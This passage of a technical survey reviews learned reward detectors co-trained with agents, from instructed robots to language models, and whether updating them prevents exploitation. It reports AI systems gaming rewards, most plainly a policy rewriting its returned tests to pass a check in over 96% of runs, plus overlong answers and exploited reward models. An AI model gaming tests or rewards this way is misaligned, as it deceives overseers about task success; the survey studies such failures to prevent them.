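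The walks had to resemble human ones for the extra training to help. With 15,000 random walks instead, success was 34.7%, slightly below the result without extra training. The same procedure added less than a percentage point in seen buildings, where human demonstrations were already available. The gain therefore seems to come from learning about the new building rather than from more practice with language. The agent succeeded on 49.1% of new instructions in buildings it had explored, compared with 35.7% in buildings it had not.

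An earlier system did better, reaching 62.1% in seen buildings and 64.5% in unseen ones, by using information that Zhou and Small withheld, such as goal positions or the correct action at each step. Like the AGILE paper, theirs does not compare the method with a policy trained on a fixed detector. Such a detector could be trained on the same human routes, with generated instructions for other routes as negatives.

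### The Playroom

DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* used shorter instructions but far more of them. Pairs of people played in a virtual room full of toys and furniture. The setter received a prompt, such as "ask the other player to lift something", then looked around and typed their own instruction for the solver to carry out. The researchers recorded 610,608 episodes with 320,144 distinct instructions or questions.

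The instructions people wrote were often open to interpretation. One setter, looking at a red toy aeroplane, asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver instead lifted a blue keyboard it found there, and the episode counted as a success. A programmed reward would have needed a rule for such cases.

The detector receives the instruction and about one second of images from the solver's viewpoint. It trains as in GAIL, with the human solvers as experts, and the agent receives GAIL's reward. The researchers also trained the detector to recognise whether an image and an instruction came from the same human episode. They weighted this *language matching* loss a hundred times as heavily as the adversarial loss, because a detector with such rich inputs could otherwise use meaningless details to tell people from the agent.

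This changes how to read the test in which changing a colour word removed most of the reward. Language matching uses only human recordings to train the detector on this kind of mismatch, so the agent's attempts may have contributed little to the result. The room also contained no robot of the new colour, so the detector only had to detect that the instruction did not fit the scene. That is easier than detecting that the agent had picked up the wrong one of two robots.

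### What the adversarial reward added

The researchers compared agents trained in four ways. The first only copied human actions. The second also trained on language matching and on recognising which objects were in view. The third added the adversarial reward, using instructions generated by another copy of the agent. The fourth replaced half of those generated instructions with recorded human ones, replayed in the same rooms. People judged recordings of the agents' behaviour, and programs checked success on simple test tasks with fixed wording.

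| Training | Success judged by people | Lift an object | Go to a place | Put one object near another | Count objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 20.1% | 13% | 35% | 14% | 27% |
| With the extra recognition tasks | 37.3% | 55% | 47% | 19% | 34% |
| With the adversarial reward | 46.8% | 76% | 64% | 32% | 32% |
| With human instructions replayed | 57.0% | 79% | 69% | 37% | 28% |
| Humans | over 90% | 93% | 84% | 65% | 85% |

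Adding the adversarial reward raised human-judged success by 9.5 percentage points, the best evidence that a co-trained detector helps with instructions written by people. Replaying human instructions added another 10.2 points. An agent that invents its own tasks sometimes sets impossible ones, especially early in training, and a reward for completing them is of little use. The final agent did equally well in live sessions with people, succeeding 59.0% of the time.

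Almost all of the improvement was in movement. Counting did not improve, and the agent became slightly worse at saying whether an object was in the room until the researchers added replay. The detector's short memory may be responsible, since one second of images can show that a solver is lifting a duck but not how many ducks are in an L-shaped room.

The adversarial reward also needed a competent policy to start from. On a simpler task, putting a named object on a bed, an agent trained on the adversarial reward without copying never improved on its random starting behaviour. An agent that only copied learned to put objects on the bed but chose them at random. Combining copying with the adversarial reward worked reasonably well, but copying plus the extra recognition tasks worked at least as well, and the best agent used all three.

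As in the navigation study, the comparison does not isolate the effect of co-training. The third agent, unlike the second, practised in the room, which it could also have done with a fixed detector. The researchers trained each version only twice and kept the better run, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

### Testing a fixed judge on the same instructions

The group did train a fixed detector, but only to evaluate agents. They trained it on human episodes that people had labelled as successes or failures. Its balanced accuracy was 82.2% on new human episodes but 62.5% on the best agent's episodes. Human raters averaged 90.2%.

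Part of the problem was that human episodes ended soon after the task was done, whereas the agent's ran for a fixed time, so success usually came earlier in the agent's videos. A detector trained only on human behaviour had few examples of early success to learn from. Training on the agent's attempts could close this sort of gap, although a few thousand labelled attempts might also close it.

The same detector was still good at ranking agents. Its estimates of their overall success rates tracked human judgements with an R² of 0.923. Errors on individual episodes can cancel out in an average over thousands of episodes, but not when the detector's output for each episode determines a reward.

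### New combinations and new words

To test generalisation, the researchers removed every episode that contained an orange duck, about 23,000 episodes, but kept other orange objects and ducks of other colours. They also left orange ducks out of the rooms where the agent practised. The agent still lifted orange ducks on request almost as well as one trained on all the data, even with other ducks in the room. Like AGILE on its withheld instructions, it could combine familiar words in new ways.

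The group's next agent, described in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), could not handle nouns or verbs that were missing from its training data, but it learned them quickly from human demonstrations. Less than 12 hours of demonstrations were enough for questions and requests about a drum, and about one hour was enough for the verb "to clear", as in clearing a table. These results concern policies, and a policy that also learns by copying can perform well even when its detector is poor. Nobody checked whether the Playroom detector scored attempts at unfamiliar instructions correctly.

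### Why the successors dropped the adversarial reward

The 2021 agent learned by copying human actions and matching images to language, without the adversarial reward. It succeeded in more than 70% of live sessions in a larger environment with several rooms. The team's only stated reason for omitting the reward is that it wanted a simpler training procedure.

On the original Playroom data, the new agent beat the earlier copying agent by an average of 20% across the test tasks. The team did not compare it with the two agents trained with the adversarial reward, which had averaged 52% and 57% on those tasks, against about 45% for the earlier copying agent. If the 20% is a relative improvement, the new agent scored about 53%, roughly level with the weaker adversarial agent. If it means 20 percentage points, the new agent beat both. Either way, a better network and training procedure matched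 much of the gain from the adversarial reward.

The group returned to reinforcement learning in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), this time with a reward based on human judgement. People watched recordings and marked the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake, producing about 5.1 million marks. The team used these marks to train a model that gave a score, U, for how well an episode was going. Training used the formula that Christiano and colleagues applied to pairs of clips, but compared two moments of the same episode. The agent's reward at each step was the change in U. The team also created extra failures by swapping instructions between episodes, as they had when training the earlier detector.

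The resulting agent succeeded in 89% of live sessions, or 93% of the human rate, and did significantly better than an agent trained only to imitate people. The paper does not compare this reward with an adversarial one, but there is reason to expect an advantage, because marks for progress can reward behaviour that is better than the recordings, while a discriminator rewards resemblance to people, including their lapses and clumsiness. The group had already named those flaws as a limit of imitation in 2020. On requests to build towers, the agent surpassed people after the team had twice collected new episodes, labelled them and updated the reward model.

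The team still expected the reward model to become outdated. They describe such models as "local", meaning that their judgements are useful only near the behaviour that people have labelled, so people must keep adding labels during training. The team thus agrees with AGILE's supporters that the reward model has to keep up with the agent, and with Singh and colleagues that people have to supply the labels.

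The team also trained some agents on the six test tasks using the programmed, correct reward. These agents did well with generated instructions but struggled when people gave the instructions. A perfect reward for generated instructions therefore could not replace an imperfect one learned from human language, and high success rates in worlds like AGILE's are weak evidence of how an agent will handle ordinary requests.

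### Instructed robots in 2025 and 2026

Recent robotics research has used parts of AGILE's method separately. *Sensor-Space Based Robust Kinematic Control of Redundant Soft Manipulator by Learning* (2025) keeps the adversarial training. Its discriminator takes a state, an action and a goal, and learns to distinguish expert demonstrations from a soft robot arm's attempts. But the system learns to control the arm's movement rather than to follow written instructions.

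Other systems use language instructions without adversarial training. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) use a small set of demonstrations to train a reward model that takes instructions as input, then use that model to adapt a robot's policy to new variations of its tasks. They report that this made existing policies for a physical two-armed robot five times better, without demonstrations of the new tasks. The policy trains on the robot's own attempts, while the reward model learns how to interpret instructions from the earlier data.

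*DexWAC* (2026) comes closer to co-training. It first uses demonstrations with instructions to train a policy, a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state, and a model of how the world responds. It then adapts the critic and the world model to the policy's real attempts, so that both stay accurate in the states the robot reaches. Co-training a goal detector serves the same purpose, but the detector learns to tell the robot from an expert instead of predicting future reward.

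Wu and colleagues keep training their reward model on labelled attempts, and their method can also give failures partial credit. The program groups the successful attempts into clusters and gives each failure a target score between 0 and 1, with higher targets for failures closer to the centre of a cluster. This should help a robot that rarely succeeds, because it distinguishes a near miss from an aimless movement. It could also preserve a loophole, because an attempt that opens the wrong drawer may look much like a success. The model would then learn to give that attempt a high score even though a person had correctly labelled it a failure.

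## Whether updating prevents exploitation when language models are trained

Since 2025, researchers have adapted AGILE's design to language models. A prompt replaces the instruction, an answer from a person or a stronger model is the positive example, and answers from the model being trained are the attempts. Several groups have also compared a policy trained on a fixed detector with one trained on a detector that keeps learning, which the AGILE paper did not do.

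The design fits text badly in one respect, because a prompt usually comes with a single reference answer, whereas AGILE had many positive examples per instruction. Many other answers may be just as good, but a discriminator that memorised the references would reject them all. To do better, it has to generalise across prompts and learn what reference answers have in common that the model's answers lack, which could be correctness but could also be length, tone or layout.

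Suppose that 95% of the reference answers are correct and 80% use bullet points, while 60% of the model's answers are correct and 20% use bullet points. Suppose also that layout and correctness are unrelated in both sets. Correct answers without bullet points make up p = 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 of the reference answers and q = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the model's, so their ideal score is 0.28. Wrong answers with bullet points have p = 0.04 and q = 0.08, so they score 0.33. A wrong answer without bullet points scores 0.03, so the model gains more by adding them than by correcting its mistake.

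If the discriminator keeps learning, the advantage of using bullet points is temporary. Once the model also uses them 80% of the time, the correct answer without bullet points scores 0.61 and the wrong answer with them scores 0.11. A fixed discriminator would keep giving the old scores, which reward bullet points.

Most of the methods below train the policy with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

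### A fixed and an updated reward model on the same problems

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to solve mathematics problems. Their detector, VerifyRM, estimates the probability that a solution is correct, given the problem and a reference answer. Because it sees the reference answer, VerifyRM can accept a solution that reaches the same answer in a different way. They first trained it on about 58,700 solutions by eleven language models. They then trained some policies with a frozen copy of VerifyRM and others with a copy that they updated at every step.

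The updates need pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, which Hong and colleagues obtain as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem.
2. Math-Verify, a program that extracts a solution's final answer and compares it with the reference, checks them. One of the solutions it accepts, chosen at random, becomes the positive example.
3. An assistant language model rewrites this solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. Math-Verify confirms that the new answer is wrong, and the rewritten solution becomes the negative example.
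4. VerifyRM trains to score the first solution above the second. If the program cannot build a valid pair, it skips the problem.

Math-Verify suits this job because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct. However, it rejected 204 of the 549 correct solutions, often because it could not parse their format. VerifyRM handles such formats better, which is the reason for using a learned reward.

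The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| VerifyRM, fixed | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| VerifyRM, updated | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(These averages come from the individual benchmark scores. For Qwen with the fixed reward model, the paper prints an average of 38.91%, but the five scores average 29.17%.)

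In the training curves for the fixed reward model, Qwen's accuracy on MATH500, one of the benchmarks, fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its reward rose to nearly 1.0. The results table lists the same run's accuracy as 29.7%, so it presumably kept falling. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%.

The updated VerifyRM was hardly more accurate than the fixed one on a standard test, staying around 89.7% throughout training compared with the fixed model's 89.4%. An engineer comparing these scores would have had no reason to expect that only one of the models would ruin the policy.

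Updating therefore prevented a collapse of 18 to 29 percentage points. But the policies trained on Math-Verify alone did not collapse either, and those trained with the updated VerifyRM scored only about half a point higher. The updates also depend on Math-Verify for their labels. In this respect Cooper is closer to VICE-RAQ than to AGILE, although VICE-RAQ relies on a person to answer questions and Cooper relies on a program. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a domain where such a program exists.

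Cooper also differs from AGILE in its negatives, which are correct solutions with an error inserted, so the solutions that fool VerifyRM never enter its training data as failures. The updates may work because the two solutions in a pair share the policy's current style and differ mainly in whether the answer is right, which teaches VerifyRM to ignore everything else. Or the constant changes may keep the policy from settling on any one exploit. Updating VerifyRM on pairs built only from the starting model's solutions would show whether the pairs have to come from the current policy.

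### Updating without a checker

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, ran a similar comparison without a checker. They trained open models, the students, to imitate GPT-5-Chat, the teacher, using its answers to 200,000 prompts. Their discriminator starts as a copy of the student and gives each answer a score D. It minimises

−log σ( D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer) )

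where σ turns the difference into a probability. The loss is 0.13 if the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. As in AGILE, the student's answer always counts as the worse one, whether or not it is.

In the run with a fixed discriminator, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers, trained the discriminator on the student's output for two epochs, and then froze it. After about 300 steps of training on the frozen discriminator's scores, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers averaged 329 on the main test set. When they kept updating the discriminator, training remained stable for thousands of steps and they saw no exploitation.

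This supports AGILE's original claim more strongly than Cooper does, because neither the reward nor the discriminator's labels depended on an outside check. The fixed discriminator had also trained on the student's own answers rather than on random text, but only on answers written before the student began to optimise the score.

Ye and colleagues did use an outside judge, GPT-4o, to choose which models to report. Among checkpoints with answers of acceptable length, they picked the one GPT-4o rated highest. This cannot explain why the co-trained run stayed stable, but it may have improved the published scores. On a scale where 50 means as good as GPT-4o's own answers, the 14-billion-parameter student rose from 50.0 to 52.1 on the main test set. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers alone reached 50.6. Human judges also preferred the co-trained students in most comparisons.

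Even the five selected students each wrote answers on the main test set that were 11% to 36% longer than before training and longer than the teacher's average. Fine-tuning alone kept the students close to the teacher's length. A discriminator that rewards resemblance to the teacher should have discouraged the extra length, so it may have retained a mild version of the preference for length that ruined the other run. Another possible explanation is that the longer answers were better.

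Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, repeated the method with three other judges. Depending on the judge, its average advantage over fine-tuning was 0.5, 0.1 or 1.9 points for a Qwen student and 1.1, 2.4 or 1.7 points for a Llama student. The advantage was always positive but sometimes very small.

They also prove what the discriminator's ideal score is under this loss. For an answer y to a prompt x, it equals

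log [ teacher's frequency of y / frequency of y among the negatives ]

plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The reward for an answer therefore changes with what the student has recently written. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the student does the opposite. A then scores log 16, or 2.77, more than B. If half of the negatives come from earlier versions of the student that gave A and B equally often, the gap is 2.01. The answers are the same in both cases.

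When Ma and colleagues drew half of the discriminator's training pairs from recent steps, average scores rose by another 1.0 to 2.0 points. In one run without these older pairs, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below 50% at six of 748 updates, meaning it preferred the student's answers to the teacher's more often than not. With the older pairs, this happened once. Updating therefore did not always keep the discriminator ahead of the student, but the discriminator recovered each time.

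### Critics that look for one mistake

A detector can also point to something that an outside check can verify. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic reads the policy's answer and names one way it is likely to be wrong. For a biography this is a factual claim, and for a program it is a test case. A validator then checks only that item. If the critic has found a real error, it earns a reward of 1 and the policy earns 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

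The method relies on the fact that an answer meets every requirement exactly when the smallest R(c) is 1, where R(c) is 1 if the answer meets requirement c and 0 if it does not. Checking the requirement with the smallest R(c) is therefore as good as checking all of them, provided that the critic can find it.

Every reward in this method comes from the validator, so the critic only chooses what the validator checks. The experiments with a frozen critic test whether the critic has to keep improving at this choice. The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies written by a model with 4 billion parameters.

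| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Trained critic, random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
| Fixed critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

When random verdicts replaced the validator's, training made the policy slightly worse. Training therefore needs the validator's outside check, which an adversarial critic cannot replace.

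The comparison between the two critics is less clear. The policy trained with the fixed critic had a slightly higher share of correct facts because it stated fewer facts. *RLAC* treats this as a superficial gain, but the policy also made fewer errors, and the reward did not encourage it to include more facts. Whether its biographies are worse depends on how much a reader values the four correct facts they leave out.

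The critics' accuracy is a better argument for updating. As training went on, the validator judged about 81% of the facts flagged by the fixed critic to be correct, which gives that critic a success rate of about 19%. For the trained critic, the validator judged about 60% to be correct by the sixteenth round, a success rate of about 40%. About 18% of the facts in both policies' test biographies were wrong. If that was also true during training, the fixed critic did no better than picking facts at random, and the trained critic did about twice as well.

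On programming problems, the share of the fixed critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Before training, the policy solved 91.5% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard benchmark. It solved 92.1% after training with the fixed critic and 93.3% after training with the trained critic, a difference of two problems.

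The reduction in validator calls is larger. For biographies written by a model with 8 billion parameters, *RLAC* reached 88.9% correct facts with 76,800 calls, while a method that verified every fact reached 86.7% with 438,949.

### Dividing the gain between the checker and the updates

The Generative Adversarial Reasoner, a method that combines a checker with a discriminator, comes with an experiment that separates their contributions. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, cut a model's reasoning on a mathematics problem into short slices and had a smaller language model judge whether each slice was sound. The reasoning model's reward is

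R = 1{final answer correct} + share of slices judged sound

A wrong answer gets a reward of at most 1, even if its reasoning completely fools the discriminator, and a correct answer gets at least 1. The policy can therefore never get a higher reward from a wrong answer than from a correct one.

Before policy training, the discriminator learned from judgements by OpenAI's o4-mini. During policy training, two further rewards can update it. The adversarial reward trains it to distinguish slices of reference solutions from slices of the policy's solutions. The alignment reward trains it to give verdicts that match whether the solution reached the correct answer, which again requires the checker. The table shows accuracy on two sets of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

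| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Answer check only | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| With an ordinary fixed critic | 56.7% | 40.4% |
| With the fixed discriminator | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| Discriminator updated by the alignment reward | 59.4% | 42.8% |
| Discriminator updated by the adversarial reward | 60.2% | 43.3% |
| Discriminator updated by both | 61.3% | 44.3% |

On the 2024 AIME problems, the answer check added 2.3 points, the fixed discriminator another 2.3, and updating the discriminator a further 2.7. The adversarial reward alone adds 1.6 points over the fixed discriminator, and this part of the gain needs no new labels of success. These gains are small: each year's AIME has 30 problems, so even 2.7 points is less than one problem. But they are averages over three training runs with ten evaluations each, and the order is nearly the same in both years.

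The fixed discriminator improved the policy, whereas the fixed reward model in Cooper ruined its policy. The answer check in the reward is probably one reason, because it limits how much the policy can gain by misleading the discriminator. Updating therefore matters less when an outside check already determines most of the reward.

Liu and colleagues also removed the answer check. The policy wrote only the first three slices of its reasoning and was rewarded only with the discriminator's score. It reached 57.7% on AIME 2024 after 6 hours of training, compared with 56.3% after 16 hours with the answer check alone. This suggests that the discriminator can guide a policy without a checker, at least over a short stretch of reasoning. They did not report results for a fixed discriminator in this setting, where updating should matter most.

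### Learning a reward from worked solutions

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to train a model to reason from expert solutions alone. Their method, R-AIRL, builds on the adversarial inverse reinforcement learning that VICE also uses. They argue that a discriminator will mostly learn style if every expert solution is a positive example and every attempt a negative one, so they assign the labels differently:

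- The positive examples are the expert's solutions and the policy's solutions that reach the same final answer as the expert's.
- The negative examples are the policy's solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions into which the researchers have put an error.

The policy's writing and the expert's therefore each appear under both labels, so style doesn't predict the label well. This also avoids the problem that Xu and Denil raised, because the policy's successes are no longer labeled as failures.

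Fanconi and colleagues' method checks final answers against the expert's, although they describe it as needing no external verifier. For arithmetic problems, this check serves much the same purpose as Math-Verify in Cooper. It determines the discriminator's labels, not the reward. The method would be harder to apply to prompts whose answers do not end in a number or a choice from a list.

The discriminator scores individual tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model produces. It scores only the last token of a solution with a sparse reward, every fifteenth token with an interval reward, and every token with a dense reward. The table compares fine-tuning on the expert solutions with R-AIRL using the best of the three rewards in each case.

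| Task | Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Fine-tuning | 70.1% | 66.6% | 76.6% |
| | R-AIRL | 85.8% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
| Science and general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Fine-tuning | 48.1% | 47.2% | 53.9% |
| | R-AIRL | 50.6% | 43.3% | 55.6% |
| Medicine (MedReason) | Fine-tuning | 65.4% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| | R-AIRL | 67.1% | 77.6% | 69.2% |

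R-AIRL did better in seven of the nine comparisons, but only the gains in arithmetic clearly exceed the margins of error. Choosing the best reward for each case also requires an answer key to measure accuracy. The main comparison is with fine-tuning, not a fixed detector, so it does not isolate the effect of updating.

The choice of reward mattered a great deal. In arithmetic, the Qwen2.5 policy trained on the dense reward reached only 38.4% accuracy, far below fine-tuning. But when that policy generated 16 solutions to each problem and the same discriminator picked one, accuracy rose to 55.7%. The discriminator could still rank better solutions higher, even though training on its scores had not made them common. Choosing among 16 solutions gives a policy far less opportunity to exploit the discriminator's errors than a long training run does.

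### When the checker has the loophole

So far the outside check has corrected the detector. *Right in the Right Way* reports a case in which a co-trained discriminator corrected the check. The reward is

R = 1{answer passes the check} · D

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. A wrong answer earns nothing however natural it looks, and a correct answer earns little if it looks unlike the demonstrations.

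In one task, the model had to combine several numbers to reach a target and return two files, its solution and the test for it. The check ran the solution against the returned test, so the model could pass by rewriting the test. Policies trained on the check alone did this more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the discriminator, the final rate was 1%, and the share of problems the model correctly solved rose from 20% to 60%.

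In *Right in the Right Way*, cheating began to spread around step 30 of training and then fell back almost to zero. The researchers think that once cheating had become common, the discriminator learned to associate it with the model and lowered the reward for it. A frozen discriminator could not have responded this way, which suggests that updating mattered, but the paper does not compare its discriminator with a fixed one.

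The result is better than the theory predicts. Another language model wrote the demonstrations, and about a tenth of them contained the same trick, so in the ideal adversarial game the policy would end up cheating about 10% of the time. If cheating made up 1% of the policy's answers, an ideal discriminator would give a cheating answer a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91, which would encourage more cheating. The discriminator in the experiment evidently did not match this ideal.

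Without the check, a policy trained on the discriminator's score alone rarely cheated but barely improved at the task. The same happened when the task was to fix bugs in programs. There, the combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the changes as small as those made by human programmers. When the researchers added the two scores instead of multiplying them, a cheating answer could still earn a reward for passing the check after the discriminator had learned to reject it.

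In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) found a similar division of labour in music. Their policy is conditioned on a live melody, which it accompanies with chords, rather than on an instruction. When they trained it on learned measures of harmony, it exploited them by repeating a few simple chords that fit almost anything, even with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. They therefore added a discriminator that compared the policy's chords with those in a collection of real music, and updated the discriminator only when the policy had caught up.

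The discriminator receives the chords but not the melody, because the researchers wanted it to learn what natural accompaniment sounds like in general. It can penalise monotony, but the harmony rewards are still needed to measure whether the chords fit the tune. Combining the discriminator with these rewards produced more varied and better-fitting accompaniment in simulation and in sessions with 12 expert musicians. This result shows that a co-trained discriminator can protect another reward from exploitation, but not that it can measure whether a policy has followed an instruction.

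### Whether detector and policy share blind spots

These results concern exploitation that is easy to see, such as enormous answers, rewritten tests or a collapse in accuracy. Wang and colleagues' warning that the policy and evaluator can come to share blind spots concerns exploitation that remains after the obvious kind has gone. They argue that any reward compresses many qualities into one score, so very different answers can receive the same reward. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score equally, but the fabricated one is easier to write, so training pushes the policy towards it. Wang and colleagues expect that if the evaluator then adapts to the policy, the two will often stabilise these blind spots instead of removing them.

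The claim that updating the discriminator prevents exploitation is part of a hypothesis, and the mathematics of the discriminator shows when it could be true. If a fabricated argument looks the same to the discriminator as a valid one, more examples will not help, just as they would not help it distinguish two drawers that look alike. The discriminator can also miss flaws that its input doesn't show. In *Right in the Right Way*, the discriminator for bug fixes sees the finished program but not the reasoning that led to it, so it cannot penalise bad reasoning that produces a natural-looking fix.

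Fanconi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that updating can fail. In some of their runs, the learned reward rose while accuracy on new questions did not, even though the discriminator kept learning. This happened more often with the denser rewards. They attribute it to the discriminator's errors on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy. This is a failure of co-training, but a different one from a stable blind spot shared by both models.

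The longer answers from the students trained by Ye and colleagues are a milder sign of the same kind. *Right in the Right Way* also found that a discriminator trained on complete stories relied heavily on their length, which made the length of the model's stories swing widely during training. Training was more stable when the discriminator received short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead. Liu and colleagues also list the risk that the discriminator may drift towards approving too much while the policy learns to write plausible but shallow reasoning. They designed their rewards to prevent this, and the rise in correct answers suggests that it did not dominate.

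Other observations count against the warning, at least in its general form. In Ma and colleagues' run, the discriminator recovered each time the student fooled it, and in the number task cheating began to spread but then disappeared. In both cases the discriminator could learn to recognise the exploit. The warning applies to exploits it cannot learn to recognise, and people would have to sort a trained model's remaining failures by kind to find those, as Luo and colleagues did with the drawers.

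The discriminator's accuracy alone cannot show whether updating prevents exploitation, because it was also close to 50% for the agent that played the table game badly. Fanconi and colleagues treat a fall towards 50% as a good sign only when task accuracy also rises.

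## What it costs to keep the detector and the agent in balance

The language-model methods that kept updating their detectors added rules for how often to update the detector, which attempts to train it on, and how large a reward its scores can produce. They need these rules because co-training can fail in two ways. If the detector improves much faster than the policy, it gives every attempt nearly the same low score, and the policy has nothing to learn from. If the detector improves too slowly, the policy can exploit its errors, much as it would exploit a fixed detector's.

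### When every attempt scores near zero

Suppose a robot leaves a mug far from its coaster on one attempt and touching the coaster's edge on another. The table shows how much more reward the second attempt earns under three reward rules, first with a detector that has improved at about the same rate as the policy and then with one that has improved much faster.

| Detector | Score, far | Score, touching | Extra reward, log D | Extra reward, −log(1 − D) | Extra reward, threshold at 0.5 |
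|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In balance | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.48 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Far ahead | 0.000010 | 0.000012 | 0.18 | 0.000002 | 0 |

With the second detector, the thresholded reward is the same for both attempts, and −log(1 − D) is only slightly higher for the better one. The logarithm of the score still separates them because the difference between two logarithms depends on the ratio of the scores. But when both scores are this close to zero, their ratio may reflect a shadow in the image as easily as the position of the mug.

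Rescaling the rewards does not help. Fanconi and colleagues use a version of GRPO that divides each reward by the spread within its group of answers. This makes a gap of 0.18 count as much as one of 2.48, whether it reflects progress or noise. *Right in the Right Way* leaves out this division.

*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a maze. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the examples of success are all in the bottom right. Early attempts stay near the start, so a classifier can separate them perfectly from the examples with a boundary anywhere in between. If the classifier trains until its loss stops falling, it can give almost no reward outside the goal, which guides the agent no better than a reward given only on arrival.

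Engineers often respond by regularising the classifier, either with weight decay, which penalises large weights, or by stopping its training early. The score then rises gradually towards the goal, but it tends to reflect straight-line distance rather than distance through the corridors. An agent that follows the score ends up stuck against a wall, because every way round it leads through lower scores first.

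Mixup, the blending of training examples that Singh and colleagues used to smooth VICE's reward, has the same weakness in a maze. A blend of 30% success and 70% failure gets the label 0.3, so the detector can no longer fit its data by jumping from 0 to 1. But if the examples are positions, the blend of a starting point and a goal is a point on the line between them, and it gets an intermediate label even if a wall is in the way. This matters less for pushing a mug across an open table.

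### A classifier that stays uncertain

Li and colleagues' remedy is a classifier that does not reject a state until the agent has tried it. To score a state, the program would ideally do the following:

1. Add the state to the training data as a success, retrain the classifier, and record the probability *a* that it now gives to success there.
2. Add the state as a failure instead, retrain, and record the probability *b* that it gives to failure.
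3. Pay a reward of a/(a + b).

If the agent has often visited the state, adding one "success" label hardly changes the classifier's prediction, so *a* stays small. If the data contain nothing similar, the classifier can fit either label, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the reward is close to one half.

The result is exact when every state has its own parameter. Let a state occur G times among the success examples and N times among the attempts. Adding a success gives a = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1), and adding a failure gives b = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1), so

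r = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2).

For a state that is in none of the examples, the reward after N visits is 1/(N + 2), which is 0.5 before the first visit, 0.1 after 8 visits and 0.01 after 98. The agent therefore gets a reward for reaching new states, and the reward shrinks each time it returns. The same happens when it repeatedly exploits a loophole.

Xu and Denil's objection still applies to the formula, however. Suppose 100 examples are spread evenly over ten valid outcomes, and 60 of the agent's 100 attempts reach the same one of these outcomes. That outcome gets a reward of 11/72 = 0.15, almost the same as the 0.14 it would get from an ordinary discriminator, while a state that appears in neither the examples nor the attempts gets 0.5.

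In practice the classifier is a neural network, so states that resemble the success examples receive higher rewards than other unfamiliar states. When a robot arm had to raise a ball to a set point, the reward rose smoothly towards that point even though the arm had never lifted the ball there. The agent therefore explores mainly in useful directions.

Retraining twice for every state would be far too slow. In the maze it took about 15 seconds per state, or more than four hours for each round of 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues therefore use meta-learning, which prepares the network so that a single training step comes close to full retraining. A round then took 39 seconds, compared with 23.5 for an ordinary classifier. Across all their tasks, rounds took 1.4 to 2 times as long as with an ordinary classifier.

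The method outperformed VICE on all seven simulated tasks: two mazes, three robot-arm tasks, a maze for a four-legged robot, and a task in which a robotic hand repositions an object. VICE had been tuned for each task, with weight decay and mixup among the options. Agents trained with VICE often got closer to the goal and then got stuck.

Two further tests separate the reward for novelty from the guidance provided by the success examples. When Li and colleagues trained the uncertain classifier without success examples and added its reward to that of an ordinary classifier, the agent did poorly, so novelty alone does not explain the results. They also scrambled the maze's coordinates so that neighbouring places no longer looked alike, which meant that only the reward for novelty could have helped. The method still solved this maze in most runs, but it did better in the original.

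These classifiers received positions and joint angles, not camera images, and each served a single goal. The method also gives more weight to training data near the state in question, measured by straight-line distance, and Li and colleagues tuned that distance separately for each task. Distance between camera images would be a much poorer measure of how similar two states are. It would also be unsafe to freeze such a detector and reuse it, as Bahdanau and colleagues did with AGILE's, because the method rewards unfamiliar states and relies on later updates to remove that reward.

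### Outdated rewards and forgotten loopholes

Even a well-balanced detector makes learning harder because its rewards change as it trains. Many algorithms save experience and train on it repeatedly, since new experience is hard to collect on a real robot. If they also save the rewards, the policy will keep learning from outdated ones. For example, if a robot once earned a reward of 1 for opening the wrong drawer, that reward would stay in the saved data even after the detector had learned to reject that outcome.

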